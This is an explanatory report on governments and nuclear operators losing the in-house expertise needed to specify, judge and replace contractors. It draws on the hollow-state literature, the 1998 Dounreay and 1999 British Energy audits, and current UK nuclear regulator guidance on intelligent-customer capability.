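# The hollow state and the intelligent customer: when governments can no longer judge or replace their contractors

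## What a hollow state is, and what a buyer needs to know

A hollow state is a government that acts largely through companies, charities and other outside bodies instead of its own staff. It still makes policy and raises taxes, but outsiders run much of what citizens would recognise as its work, such as clinics, job centres, computer systems and building sites. In *Contracting Fairness*, a statement to the US Congress, Donald Kettl (2016) put federal spending on contracts at $439 billion for the 2015 financial year, about 38% of the government's discretionary spending.

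A government that hands work to a contractor can lose its knowledge of that work, though it need not. The people who understood the work were often the people who did it, and they leave once someone else takes over. Without them, the government may not know what to ask for or whether it has received it, and may find no one else who can do the work.

### Where the term comes from

Two American scholars of public administration, H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan, popularised the term "hollow state" through their work in the 1990s. They studied the social services, above all mental health care, that American governments pay firms and nonprofit organisations to deliver. Milward and Provan (2000) drew together ten years of this research in *Governing the Hollow State*. They use the term as a metaphor for the growing use of third parties to deliver services and, more generally, to act in the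 state's name. Most of the research examined which structures and incentives allow a government to control these third parties, and which of them improve the services. Milward and Provan wrote that it had also raised, but not answered, a question about legitimacy: does dealing only with a charity's staff, and never with an official, change how far citizens accept the state's authority?

Hollowness comes in degrees. Milward (2014), in *The increasingly hollow state*, describes a measure that counts the steps between the source of taxpayers' money and its use. A ministry that pays a clinic directly is one step away from the patient, while one that pays a regional body, which pays a management company, which pays the clinic, is three steps away. In Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?*, Milward worried that contracting could exceed a government's ability to control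 it, but he thought such systems could perform reasonably well if the arrangement is stable, funding matches the number of clients, and the government deals with its lead contractor in a fairly centralised way. The evidence for what makes these networks effective is narrow, though. Milward and Provan (2003), in *Managing the hollow state*, relied on a study of mental health care in four cities and a four-year study of one city's system.

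A similar phrase, the "hollowing out of the state", refers to a broader and more contested claim. The political scientist R.A.W. Rhodes argued in 1994 that privatisation, the transfer of civil servants to semi-independent agencies, and the growing reach of European institutions were together weakening British central government. He argued that the resulting fragmentation would make it less clear who was accountable for what and leave ministers with less control. Contracting is only one part of this. *Whither the centre* (Ward, 2024) describes a school of thought in which power spreads up to international organisations, down to local and devolved governments, and sideways to private firms, charities and arm's-length bodies.

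Saward (1997), in *In Search of the Hollow Crown*, doubted most of the claim that states had been hollowed out. He reasoned that a hollow state must be one whose centre has lost capacity, so he examined whether prime ministers and their senior colleagues could still impose their will. He found little sign that they could not in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia or Canada. Margaret Thatcher's government sold industries and broke up the civil service because it wanted to, which looks more like strength than weakness. Ministers who hand operations to an agency also gain some protection when things go wrong. Saward thought leaders were reshaping the state, and he conceded real hollowing only in its dealings with international markets and institutions.

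This is a persuasive reply to a thesis about power, but it does not address the narrower worry about knowledge. A minister can force through any reform and still employ nobody who could read a contractor's code. Saward remarks that hollowing out civil servants' jobs would not make the centre hollow, and might even strengthen it by letting ministers divide and rule. But those jobs are the ones that matter when a government buys technical work.

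### Why governments contract out

The National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000) defines outsourcing as contracting for a service while keeping control of the assets and oversight of the work. Governments usually outsource to save money, but the savings are hard to check. Kettl told Congress that there was no consistent method for comparing the cost of public and private provision. He cited a watchdog group's survey that found federal employees cheaper in 33 of 35 occupations, but added that in other cases contracting unquestionably saves money. Contractors also bring expertise that a government lacks or needs only for a year or two. They can be quicker too, and politicians often see contracts as a way around a slow bureaucracy.

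Limits on staff numbers are the most troublesome of these reasons, because a cap can remove the people who would oversee a contractor along with the people who did the work. Wong, Horn and colleagues (2000), in *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, blamed such caps for a fall in the US Army's scientists and engineers from 16,600 in 1991 to 14,330 at the end of 1998. As the number of federal architects and engineers fell, many agencies that already hired firms to design and construct their buildings began hiring firms to manage the projects too, according to Government Executive's *Agencies turn to contractors to acquire new buildings* (2001).

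### The smart buyer

*Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994) makes the best-known argument that contracting needs a capable government. Kettl was responding to reformers of left and right who, in the 1980s and early 1990s, expected competition to discipline suppliers. He argued that governments rarely buy in truly competitive markets. His case studies ranged from a federal telephone system to the production of nuclear weapons, and he found that the more imperfect the market, the worse the management problems. That makes sense, because a supplier with no rivals has little to fear from a customer who does not look closely. Kettl wanted government to be a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought.

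Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, summarizes Kettl's complaint as three basic questions that governments had not equipped themselves to answer: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what they had bought. The third can be hard to answer for something like a software system, which a buyer can own for years without knowing what is in it. Two decades after the book, Kettl was still telling Congress that a smart buyer needs smart employees, and that a government should close the skill gap in its purchasing workforce before it contracts more. He also warned that heavy reliance on contractors for long-term work could erode the government's own capacity.

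This is hard even with good staff. Klijn points out in *Governing Networks in the Hollow State* that contracting assumes the buyer can specify the product and monitor the supplier. The specification is also the standard for judging the result. Yet governments often want help with problems they do not understand well. Klijn, who has pollution and similar policy disputes in mind, concludes that contracting out suits only a limited number of cases, where the parties agree on the type of solution and the facts behind it. Street cleaning would meet those conditions, but a computer system of a kind that nobody has built before might not.

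British nuclear regulators call a capable buyer an "intelligent customer". Their formal definition, in plain words, describes a buyer that can see when work is needed, specify it, set the standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result. "Intelligent client", "informed customer" and "smart buyer" mean the same thing.

### Specify, judge, replace

This report focuses on three abilities a buyer needs. The buyer must be able to specify the work, which means describing what it wants precisely enough that a supplier's work could clearly fail to match. It must also be able to judge whether the supplier delivered, and to replace the supplier by moving the work to another firm or to its own staff.

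A householder who hires a builder to fix a damp bedroom needs to be able to specify the job, judge the work and replace the builder. Specifying the job requires knowing that the aim is to keep water out of the wall, and that fresh plaster alone won't do that. Judging the work means finding out, before the last payment, whether the wall behind the new plaster is dry. Replacing the builder halfway through is possible if there are other builders in town, somebody has the drawings, and the family can live in the house in the meantime.

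A buyer can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A householder may describe the finished room in detail but not know whether there is insulation behind the plasterboard. A retired bricklayer can tell sound work from bad and still commission a room that the family turns out not to need. Someone with twenty builders nearby can dismiss one a month without ever learning whether the next is better. The most miserable is probably the owner who can see that the work is bad but can't easily change builders because it is November and the roof is off.

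Kettl's list of a smart buyer's tasks includes choosing a supplier, while the list here has replacing a supplier instead. A buyer chooses a supplier before the work starts, when several bidders are eager to please. A government can be good at running these competitions and still be unable to replace the winner later, because by then the winner holds the records and knows the quirks of the job.

The National Research Council held that the buyer's own staff should make the important decisions. An agency should define its project, choose the measures of progress and make the overall assessment, though a contractor may collect the data and even do the day-to-day monitoring. For any other task, the council proposed a two-step test. The agency keeps the task if it involves deciding important matters. If it does not, the agency still keeps it if a contractor who did it would gain undue influence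 over such decisions, as might happen with a firm that evaluates other contractors or helps to draft the statement of work. The council allowed that an agency may have to buy help even with defining a project, which makes the division somewhat less clear.

### Commercial skill and technical understanding

Commercial skill is the ability to draft a contract, negotiate a price and hold a supplier to the terms. Technical understanding is knowledge of what is being bought. A buyer may have plenty of commercial skill but very little technical understanding. The National Research Council lists both among the skills that successful owners of building projects need, with contracts and negotiation under one heading, and an understanding of the whole construction process and several branches of engineering under another.

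Scholars have disagreed over what a government needs to know to buy well. Steven Kelman, who had run US federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, put more weight on commercial skill in *Remaking Federal Procurement*. He wrote that a government buying computers or job training "need not know how to produce" them, but must do three things well: develop a business strategy (the requirements, the type of contract, the incentives), select the right suppliers, and administer the contract after signing it. Wong and colleagues, writing about weapons, used "smart buyer" for the technical element alone, meaning in-house scientists and engineers who can stand up to their counterparts in industry.

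Much of this disagreement depends on what the government is buying. A buyer doesn't need to know how to build a laptop, because they can compare rival laptops and published prices. But two tasks on Kelman's own list, setting requirements and administering a contract, become technical when the product is new or made to order, because administering a contract includes accepting or rejecting what is delivered. A lawyer having work done on their house could write and enforce a strict penalty for late completion without noticing that a beam is too thin.

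Technical understanding is probably also the harder of the two to keep. Each new contract gives the commercial staff some practice but moves engineering work from the government's engineers to the contractor. The Army's main supply and research command already outsourced about two-thirds of its science and technology budget, and Wong and colleagues warned that if this went too far, government scientists would do little except monitor contractors and would steadily lose the ability to do the work themselves. This was a forecast, and they judged the Defense Department's technical ability to be sufficient in 2000. They also surveyed 55 Army staff about what makes a good smart buyer. General engineering experience ranked highest and time in industry lowest, with education and recent hands-on research in between, though no factor stood far ahead of the rest. Managers picked the respondents, so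 the result is only informed opinion.

None of the Army's 27 research and development achievement awards for 1996 went to anyone for being a smart buyer, which suggests that the role did little for an engineer's career. The National Research Council recommended that agencies whose job is to provide buildings keep some of the planning, design or construction management in-house, so that junior staff learn by doing it. It added that having such staff does not guarantee that they stay proficient.

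### Lock-in, prime contractors and insourcing

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would be so expensive or risky that the buyer stays despite poor terms. It often happens because only the supplier has the necessary knowledge. The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) explains that when only the provider knows in detail how a computer system works, only the provider can supply new components or licences, and prices rise without competition. The Commission estimated the unnecessary cost to the public sector at about €1.1 billion a year. It recommended that public bodies buy to common standards that rival suppliers can also meet. This also takes expertise, and according to Polis' *New EC policy on procurement of interoperable ICT*, the Commission believed that many organisations could not tell which standards were relevant to their needs, or feared the initial cost of a change and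 the loss of data.

Large projects often involve dozens of suppliers, and a buyer may prefer to deal with one. A prime contractor is a supplier that holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers for the buyer. This saves the buyer a lot of coordination, but it also adds a step between the public money and the work, and the prime contractor's staff, rather than the buyer's, learn how the parts fit together.

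Insourcing means bringing contracted work back to the buyer's own staff. It demands more of a government than changing suppliers, which requires people who can specify and judge the work. To insource, the government needs people who can do the work, and they must be in place by the day the contractor stops.

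## Dounreay and British Energy, 1998 to 1999: inspectors find operators short of their own experts

In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland, and the area that handled nuclear fuel lost power for 16 hours. Dounreay was once Britain's centre for developing fast-breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more fuel than they consume. By 1998 the main task of its operator, a public body named the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), was to decommission the site by removing the fuel and waste and dismantling the plant.

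On 1 June, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, whose Nuclear Installations Inspectorate oversaw safety at nuclear sites, sent in a team. Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, shows that the team's terms of reference began with "the effects of contractorisation", meaning the handing of work to contractors.

The team made 143 recommendations that September. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported that the inspectors found "many chronic safety problems" but no immediate danger, and that they suspected UKAEA had been running plants without clear knowledge of some of the risks. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reported their central finding that four years of reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" that the site was poorly placed to carry out its own decommissioning.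 UKAEA also depended too heavily on contractors for key functions.

About 1,000 fuel elements were still inside a reactor that had shut down in 1977. Some had jammed, and UKAEA had not yet developed a way to get them out. A buyer can't easily specify a job for a contractor when none of its own people know how it could be done. The problems also went beyond contracting. Staff said senior managers rarely walked around the plant, and the inspectors found that managers had accepted standards the rest of the nuclear industry would not.

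The regulators took almost ten years to close all the recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted nine fully closed in September 2000. The regulators had closed 89 by their 2001 report and closed the other 54 by April 2008, according to *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*. Half of those 54 needed several years of work. The rest concerned long-term strategy, such as what to do with the waste, and some of that work would take decades.

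In the meantime, UKAEA rebuilt its own staff enough to work alongside its contractors, but did not try to do without them. It reported in *Dounreay Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement* that its workforce at the site had grown from 817 to 1,158 since 1998, while annual spending had risen from under £100 million to between £140 million and £150 million. It still had about 1,000 contractors on site and spent about £80 million a year on contracts.

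### Why the inspectors turned to British Energy

British Energy was a private company that ran Britain's more modern nuclear power stations after the government privatised them in 1996. It was not itself a case of the hollow state, but its position resembled a government's in that it remained responsible for any work it paid others to do.

British Energy owned two licensees, the companies that hold nuclear site licences and are legally responsible for safety on those sites. The English licensee ran six power stations from Gloucester, and the Scottish licensee ran two from East Kilbride. A licensee is liable by law, up to a limit, for any harm from a nuclear accident on its site, even if it was not at fault, and it cannot pass this liability on. The inspectorate therefore expected a licensee to control its site through its own staff.

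The inspectorate set out this reasoning in the report of its 1999 audit, a copy of which the American campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000) filed with US regulators. In the disagreement over whether an intelligent customer needs commercial skill or technical understanding, the inspectors were clearly on the technical side. They wanted to know whether a licensee's own staff understood the plant's safety features well enough to set standards and make sure the work met them, not whether the licensee could manage contractors commercially.

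Both licensees had been cutting staff since before privatisation. In November 1996 a minister relayed British Energy's assurance that further cuts would in no way compromise its commitment to safety (Hansard, 1996). By January 2000 the company had cut just over 1,000 jobs, another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). In 1997 and early 1998 the inspectorate had examined the company's procedure for approving these cuts and found it generally acceptable.

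The licensees then began sending in poor safety reviews, falling behind on promised modifications and giving some weak technical advice. The inspectors followed up each problem separately until the problems became frequent enough to suggest a common cause. British Energy also wanted to merge the technical teams of its two licensees from January 1999. The inspectorate refused to allow this in areas that mattered for safety until it had audited both licensees.

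This audit examined the effects of the staff cuts, whereas the earlier inspections had examined the procedure for making them. The core team was ten inspectors and a team leader. They visited the two headquarters in March and April 1999, then some of the main contractors in May to see the relationship from the contractors' side as well. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, including everyone at some levels and a cross-section at others, and checked what they heard against company documents.

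### How the cuts went wrong

Both companies based their staff cuts on a forecast that they would have less technical work once in the private sector, such as fewer modifications to their stations.

At the English company, staff left even though the workload had not fallen. The company hired contractors to fill the gap, including some people it had recently paid to leave. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors on top of their own safety work. Some worked a great deal of overtime and did not record all of it, so the company could not tell how many people the work needed.

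The Scottish company was more careful than the English one but still ended up short of staff. It kept people in their posts until the planned work had fallen, and that work fell nearly as far as predicted. But the company had badly underestimated the unplanned work that comes up during a year. It relied on contractors for technical support even more than the English company did.

British Energy had a safeguard against this. Before anyone left on voluntary severance, managers had to meet preconditions, chiefly that the person's work had gone or that nobody needed the role any more. They were allowed to fill the gap with contractors or give the duties to someone else only in exceptional cases, but the English company came to do this routinely.

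Managers at both companies also turned preconditions for releasing experts into open-ended promises. For example, "provide a trained replacement before release" might become "provide training", which a manager could go on promising long after the expert had left. In some cases managers signed the forms after the person had gone. The inspectors checked only a small sample of the English company's records, so they could not say how common this was.

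Neither company had clearly defined the minimum set of skills it had to keep, so nobody could tell when one more departure would be too many. Each departure may have looked harmless by itself.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors called the lack of this minimum the overriding issue. They had expected the English company to have clearly defined the skills it needed as a licensee, but it had not. The Scottish company had made a start with a register that matched technical posts to people qualified to fill them. But its sections added people to the register in different ways, and the company had no procedure for removing someone who had stopped practising a skill.

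The cuts had also left the English company with several singleton experts, each the only person left there who knew a particular technical field. Some experts had already left for jobs elsewhere, and the company had trouble finding replacements with nuclear experience. The inspectors warned that it could not count on always being able to hire such people.

A leaked draft of the audit was more specific. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *British Energy, Amergen and U.S. Nuclear Safety* quotes its list of fields in which the company had a single expert, including graphite, fire, radiation chemistry and the way radiation makes metal brittle. According to the group, the company had no expert in severe accidents.

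The group opposed British Energy's plans to buy American reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a company spokesman dismissed as "nonsense" a newspaper's claim, based on the draft, that nobody at the Sizewell power station would be qualified to deal with a severe accident. He said the draft concerned technical support staff, not staffing at particular stations. That is a fair distinction, since a station can have a well-trained crew while its headquarters lacks a specialist. But the draft was probably not far wrong, because in the final audit report the inspectors told the English company to strengthen its expertise in graphite and severe accidents, and to "recover" its in-house capability in radiation chemistry.

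At the Scottish company, the register listed only contractors in some technical fields and nobody in at least one. The company aimed to have two qualified people for every post, at least one of them an employee, which the inspectors considered a bare minimum. Directors had told the inspectors that they would make sure no contractor knew more about an area than the licensees did, but contractors already knew more in the fields where only they were qualified.

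The audit also cast some doubt on the idea that a close, lasting relationship with a contractor makes up for lost staff. The regulator had written in *The United Kingdom's National Report* (Health and Safety Executive, 1998), published the month before the Dounreay findings, that moving knowledge to a specialist nuclear contractor "should not be problematical" if the relationship was long-term, though the licensee still had to be able to assess the contractor's work. The auditors worried most about the closest relationships. The English company had long-term "partners", and the Scottish company had "satellite offices", outside firms from which it could choose named individuals to work on its contracts.

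The inspectors accepted that the partners had real expertise and that the Scottish arrangement could make support more consistent. But they thought that under such arrangements a licensee could lose its corporate memory, give its own staff fewer chances to develop, and eventually lose control of its safety cases, which are the documented arguments and evidence that a nuclear plant is safe to operate. One English partner, which assessed whether structures were sound, was subcontracting work. The inspectors wanted an urgent review to check that this was appropriate and that the people doing the work were qualified. By Milward's way of counting, the subcontracted work was now two steps away from the company responsible for it.

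The companies had also weakened their ability to replace suppliers. Neither had a formal, workable plan for what to do if a key contractor went out of business, changed hands or withdrew its services. The English company used contractors heavily, but the inspectors found only one manager there who had anything formally written down about the intelligent-customer role.

The inspectors also found much to praise. They judged the experienced staff technically proficient and "of a uniformly high standard", and heard that managers had delayed some commercially attractive work so that safety projects could finish. Managers had successfully resisted some of the cuts. The English company had enlarged its graphite team when it was down to one expert, and some research had come back in-house. The Scottish company's civil engineers reviewed contractors' designs so thoroughly that the inspectors thought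 the review amounted to a second verification. Some groups said the cuts had made them more efficient.

The inspectors judged that the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations. They did not show that lost expertise had caused any accident, and they asked the Scottish company to review whether lost corporate memory had played a part in incidents during the cuts. The audit is therefore good evidence that the companies had lost expertise, but much weaker evidence of the effects. When the draft leaked, the inspectorate had defended warning early, saying that it could not wait until it was too late.

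### Two questions for a buyer

In an appendix, the inspectors described how to tell whether a group of staff is still an intelligent customer. Their first question, which they called the simplest, was "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" They followed it with "when was the last time you actually did such work yourself?"

The second question is more unusual. A buyer might answer yes to the first because it employs people with the right degrees and job titles, even if none of them has done the work for ten years. The inspectors thought such people would gradually lose the ability to judge a contractor's work, as well as to do it themselves.

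The inspectors started from what it takes to review a safety case. A reviewer has to understand the document and notice what is missing from it, which means recognising assumptions the contractor never stated, knowing where a method of calculation stops being reliable, and seeing where the document no longer matches the plant. Information can be kept on file, but only experienced people can interpret it and apply it to a new problem, and the inspectors believed that people lose "key detail" without hands-on practice. They also wanted staff to know the limits of their own knowledge and how much those limits mattered to the decision they were making.

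A licensee should therefore keep some of the work for its own staff. The inspectors suggested research, writing technical standards and examining basic safety questions, and they wanted in-house staff to do the original thinking wherever the business posed particular hazards. On this reasoning, the retired bricklayer who can tell sound work from bad will judge walls well for some years, but perhaps not after builders change their materials and methods.

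Engineers cannot supervise contractors while they are busy with calculations of their own. A licensee therefore needs enough people to do both, with some to spare for unexpected problems and sudden resignations. It must also recruit years ahead, because experts take a long time to train. British Energy had been adding supervision to its engineers' work while reducing the number of engineers.

Taken literally, the first question is too strict for most buyers, who often hire a contractor because they cannot do the work themselves. Elsewhere in the appendix, the inspectors allowed that in-house staff might be unable to do a piece of work, but required them to be able to specify it, lead it, and review the result before accepting it.

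They also relied on professional judgement rather than measurement, and did not estimate how quickly expertise fades or whether reviewing other people's work preserves some of it. Wong and colleagues made a similar forecast about the US Army's scientists a year later, also without measuring any decline. The argument is still persuasive for nuclear safety, where a mistake in a safety case might go unnoticed for years, but less so for a product like a laptop, whose faults usually appear quite soon.

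Applying the test also takes expertise. The inspectors remarked that professionals in a field can usually recognise one another, so the questioner needs to be one of them. Nearly two-thirds of the staff in the regulator's nuclear directorate had technical degrees and at least ten years' experience in industry, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report* (2001). A government department that wanted to put the same two questions to its own staff would need someone who could judge the answers.

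### The order to stop, and what British Energy did next

The inspectorate published its findings and 103 recommendations on 27 January 2000. It required both companies to stop their planned staff cuts until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their procedure for approving changes would not harm safety. They had four weeks to produce an action plan.

It also held back the merger of the technical teams. Each licensee had to be an intelligent customer in its own right, but under the merger an engineer employed by one would advise stations that belonged to the other. The inspectors doubted that this was acceptable even within one group of companies. The simplest solution was to combine the two licensees into one, but British Energy had commercial reasons for not doing so soon. The Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's Third National Report* (2004)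 shows that the company still had two licensees in September 2004.

The companies accepted the main findings. The inspectorate had closed only six of the 103 recommendations at the time of a progress report described in Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*. Seven more awaited its assessment, and it had not seen even a first proposal for 30. The inspectorate said these figures understated the effort, because it would not close a recommendation until it had evidence that the change worked. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, said progress had been slower than he would have liked but not unreasonable, and he did not expect to close all the recommendations much before the end of 2002.

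By then the companies had reviewed their skills from the bottom up and set up a common register, with criteria for who counted as qualified. Where few people covered a field, managers needed a contingency plan and approval from senior management. The companies were also trying to recruit in key fields. In July 1999 the inspectorate had added a condition to every nuclear site licence requiring operators to consider safety before they reorganised.

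A new procedure for hiring contractors dealt most directly with what the auditors had found. Managers first had to consider reasons not to use a contractor, such as the need to keep a skill in-house or the risk that losing the contractor would put the company's licence in doubt. Before signing a contract, they had to plan to have enough of their own staff to manage it. Once the contractor delivered the work, the company's own technical staff had to review it.

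The companies also said that their workload had now fallen by as much as they had assumed when they planned the original cuts. The inspectorate still kept its hold on further cuts to safety-related staff because it wanted to see the new procedures work first.

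## What British nuclear operators must now be able to show

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's statutory nuclear regulator since 2014, now does the work of the inspectorate that audited British Energy. Its rules cover most of what the auditors complained about. An operator must work out what expertise it needs, keep it in-house, and be able to show an inspector how it uses that expertise. The same rules bind both private companies and state-owned licensees such as Sellafield Ltd.

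### From the law to the inspector's guide

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes a licensee liable for nuclear accidents and obliges it to prevent them. ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a guide for inspectors, explains that the licensee can't pass on either duty, and that if a contractor breaks a condition of the site licence, both the contractor and the licensee are guilty of an offence. A licensee can't defer to its owners on safety either, and must have the authority to shut down its plant without asking its parent company.

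Under the same Act, ONR attaches 36 conditions to every site licence. Licence Condition 36 is the one most directly about expertise, and ONR's inspection guide *LC 36*, updated in April 2026, gives its full text. The licensee must provide and maintain "adequate financial and human resources" to run the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, the rule the inspectorate brought in during the British Energy affair. It has to classify each change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing. ONR can order the licensee to halt a change, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

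ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a licensee makes a large change through a series of small ones. British Energy lost much of its expertise in this way. Inspectors should also check more than the organisation chart, because the person in a post may lack the time or skill to do the job.

The condition does not define "adequate". To judge it for expertise and contractors, inspectors use ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (NS-TAST-GD-049, issue 7.2), which ONR last revised in July 2024.

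This guide is not law. ONR says its guides are mainly for its own staff, though it publishes them so that operators know what to expect. A companion guide, ONR's *Supply chain management arrangements for the procurement of nuclear safety related items* (2024), states that such documents are "not a prescriptive set of legal requirements". An operator could therefore satisfy the licence condition in another way, but it would have to persuade an inspector who can consult the guide.

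### Two definitions of an intelligent customer

ONR defines an intelligent customer as one that recognises when work is needed, specifies it, supervises it and accepts the result. ONR also gives a shorter definition, which it attributes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Under that definition, an intelligent customer is competent to specify the scope and standard of a product or service and to assess afterwards whether what it received meets the specification.

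The source of the shorter definition is slightly unclear. ONR's reference leads to a 2011 OECD report, but a 2016 IAEA safety standard has very similar wording. ONR's nuclear security guide, *Procurement and Intelligent Customer Capability* (2024), quotes a longer IAEA definition that is much closer to ONR's own. The longer definition requires managers to fully understand why they need a contractor, supervise the work, and review it technically before, during and after implementation.

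The shorter version leaves out recognising that work is needed and supervising it. A contractor may be too slow or too quick to say that work is needed. A buyer who inspects only the finished product may be too late to catch a faulty weld already buried in concrete.

These definitions cover specifying and judging the work but not replacing the contractor, which ONR deals with elsewhere in its guide. ONR is also stricter about terms than most writers, treating "intelligent client", the term in British government guidance on construction and property, as a related but mostly commercial idea.

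The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) sets a similar standard in its "reference levels", which describe the practice its members expect. One, which ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) quotes, requires a licensee to keep enough competent staff "in house" to specify, set standards for, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. Another requires in-house staff who understand the plant's safety case and how the plant really works.

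### What the operator must keep and what it may buy

ONR's guide sets out seven principles, starting with "core safety capability", the knowledge, experience and staff that a licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. This includes operators and managers as well as engineers, and a "design authority", the group responsible for understanding the plant's design and keeping it sound. British Energy had never defined a minimum set of skills, but a licensee must now justify the size of its core capability, and its board should make sure that any plan to shrink it is seriously challenged.

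A company building its first reactor will know less about the design than the designer does. ONR accepts this, but it never counts the designer as part of the licensee's core capability, however long the two work together. The licensee needs a plan for transferring the designer's knowledge to its own organisation as the project advances.

The second principle is that the licensee stays in control of work it contracts out. ONR allows lighter oversight where the work matters less to safety. ONR is more cautious when a licensee wants to contract out the management of an activity, because the licensee may then be unable to make its own decisions. ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and considers it good practice to train directors for the role.

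The licensee must also have a "make or buy" policy that sets out how it decides whether to use its own staff or a contractor. Cost may influence the decision but must not outweigh safety, and the policy has to cover long-term effects as well as immediate ones. ONR recognises that some established licensees may have gradually come to use more contractors without a coherent policy. Those licensees must produce evidence that the resulting arrangements are safe.

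The fourth principle ties the intelligent-customer role to named posts. Every licensee maintains a "nuclear baseline", which ONR describes as the means of demonstrating that the licensee's structure, staffing and skills are sufficient for safety. It should list every post that could affect safety, even indirectly. The licensee must mark the posts that have intelligent-customer duties, formally appoint the people who fill them and be able to show that those people are competent. On a construction project, it also needs a formal handover when one person passes these duties to another.

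The remaining principles concern the contractors. A licensee may give safety-related work only to competent contractors. Their staff must be as well qualified as the licensee's own staff would be in the same job, and this also applies at subcontractors and at factories abroad. Contractors' staff must understand why their work matters for safety. ONR also wants licensees to avoid unnecessarily long chains of subcontractors. The licensee must check that the finished work meets the specification and formally accept it. It may hire an expert to help with the check.

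### If the contractor leaves

British Energy had no workable plan for losing a key contractor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now expects every licensee to carry out a vulnerability assessment, a structured review of where it depends on particular people or firms and what would happen if they left.

The risk depends on how scarce the contractor's skill is, how much the task depends on knowledge of the site, and whether the licensee could find a qualified replacement among its own staff or on the market. It would be low for a firm that paints offices and high for the only engineer who still understands a 1970s control system, especially if that engineer works for another company.

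A licensee that depends on a single or highly specialised contractor for essential safety work must justify that choice and explain what it would do if the contract ended. The assessment should lead to action, such as training a second person, and the licensee has to track that action and review the assessment regularly. The assessment should also cover intelligent-customer posts, because the person who checks the contractor's work may be the licensee's only expert in it.

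ONR inspectors may consider whether the licensee has enough competent staff to look after the plant until a new contractor arrives. ONR does not insist that the licensee be able to take over the contractor's whole job immediately. This is a modest form of the ability to replace a supplier, but it can prevent serious damage during an expensive delay, just as a householder whose builder walks out in November can protect the house by getting a tarpaulin over the roof.

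### A safety case written by a contractor

ONR illustrates the intelligent-customer role with a safety case that a contractor prepares. For example, a licensee that wants to keep using an old tank of radioactive liquid might hire a consultancy to write the earthquake section of the safety case.

An inspector following the guide would begin with the period before the contract, asking how the licensee decided that it needed outside help and where the specification came from. A good answer might be that the licensee's structural engineer noticed that the existing calculation used the original thickness of the tank wall, had the corroded wall measured, and put the new figure in the specification. It would be worrying if the consultancy had drafted the specification and nobody qualified at the licensee had read it.

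The inspector would then ask how the licensee assessed the technical quality of the bids and why the winner suited this job. A licensee that could explain only the prices would have shown commercial skill but not technical understanding.

Once the work is under way, the licensee must make sure that the consultancy uses a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of the analysis well enough to challenge it. For example, the consultancy might have modelled the tank as full, when the liquid in a partly full tank can slosh and load the walls differently. The licensee's engineer must think to raise this, but doesn't have to rerun the model. ONR wants evidence of control in practice, so a record of the engineer's question, the consultancy's reply and the resulting change would be far more convincing than a signature on the last page.

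When the document is finished, the licensee has to explain how it decided the quality was good enough. Its own staff should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to ONR. This is probably the hardest part to fake, because people who had read only the summary would struggle to tell a specialist inspector why the consultancy chose one method over another.

### Does the operator need to be able to do the work?

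The British Energy auditors' simplest question was whether a licensee's staff could do the work themselves if the contractor disappeared. ONR now tells inspectors that a licensee "need not necessarily have the depth of knowledge required" for the detailed analysis in a safety case. The change is smaller than it may seem, because the auditors also allowed for work that in-house staff could not do. But the auditors' second question was when staff had last done the work themselves, and the current guide has no equivalent question.

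There are good reasons for the more relaxed position. A site may need an earthquake analysis once in ten years, so its own engineer would get less practice than a consultancy that does several a year. Small sites would find a strict rule especially hard to meet. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) acknowledges that a research reactor with a small workforce may need to rely more on outside technical support, and promises a pragmatic assessment.

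The main objection comes from the auditors, who argued that reviewers need hands-on practice. ONR still wants reviewers who can see the limitations of an analysis. If the auditors are right, a licensee could meet the guide for several years while its reviewers became steadily less able to find mistakes.

The relaxation seems sensible for rare, highly specialised calculations, but much riskier for analysis that a licensee relies on every month. As a partial safeguard, ONR requires any licensee considering contracting out major parts of its technical capability to assess how its core capability might decline over time, and to share that assessment with it.

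### Contractors who count as in-house

ONR also allows licensees to count "embedded contractors" towards their core safety capability. These contractors work for an outside firm or independently, but they go through the licensee's induction and competence checks, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. They can act as the intelligent customer for other contractors' work.

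ONR still prefers direct employment where possible and says it is generally the most secure source of this capability. A licensee that relies on embedded contractors must justify its balance of contractors and employees. It also needs firm arrangements to ensure that the contractors cannot leave, singly or as a group, without someone to take over.

An embedded contractor who has spent ten years at a site may know the plant much better than an employee who joined last spring. Some specialists prefer to work as contractors, and a construction project may need a certain skill for only two years. If the purpose of the rule is to have knowledgeable people present when the licensee makes a decision, it may not matter much who employs them.

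However, who employs an embedded contractor matters when the contract ends or when that employer wants its best engineer for another client. It also matters when the contractor has to review work by their own firm, a conflict of interest that ONR's guide does not discuss. Such a person would probably be ineligible for the role under the National Research Council's test of undue influence. Embedded contractors are also hard to reconcile with WENRA's requirement for "in house" staff, unless "in house" means anyone who works under the licensee's procedures.

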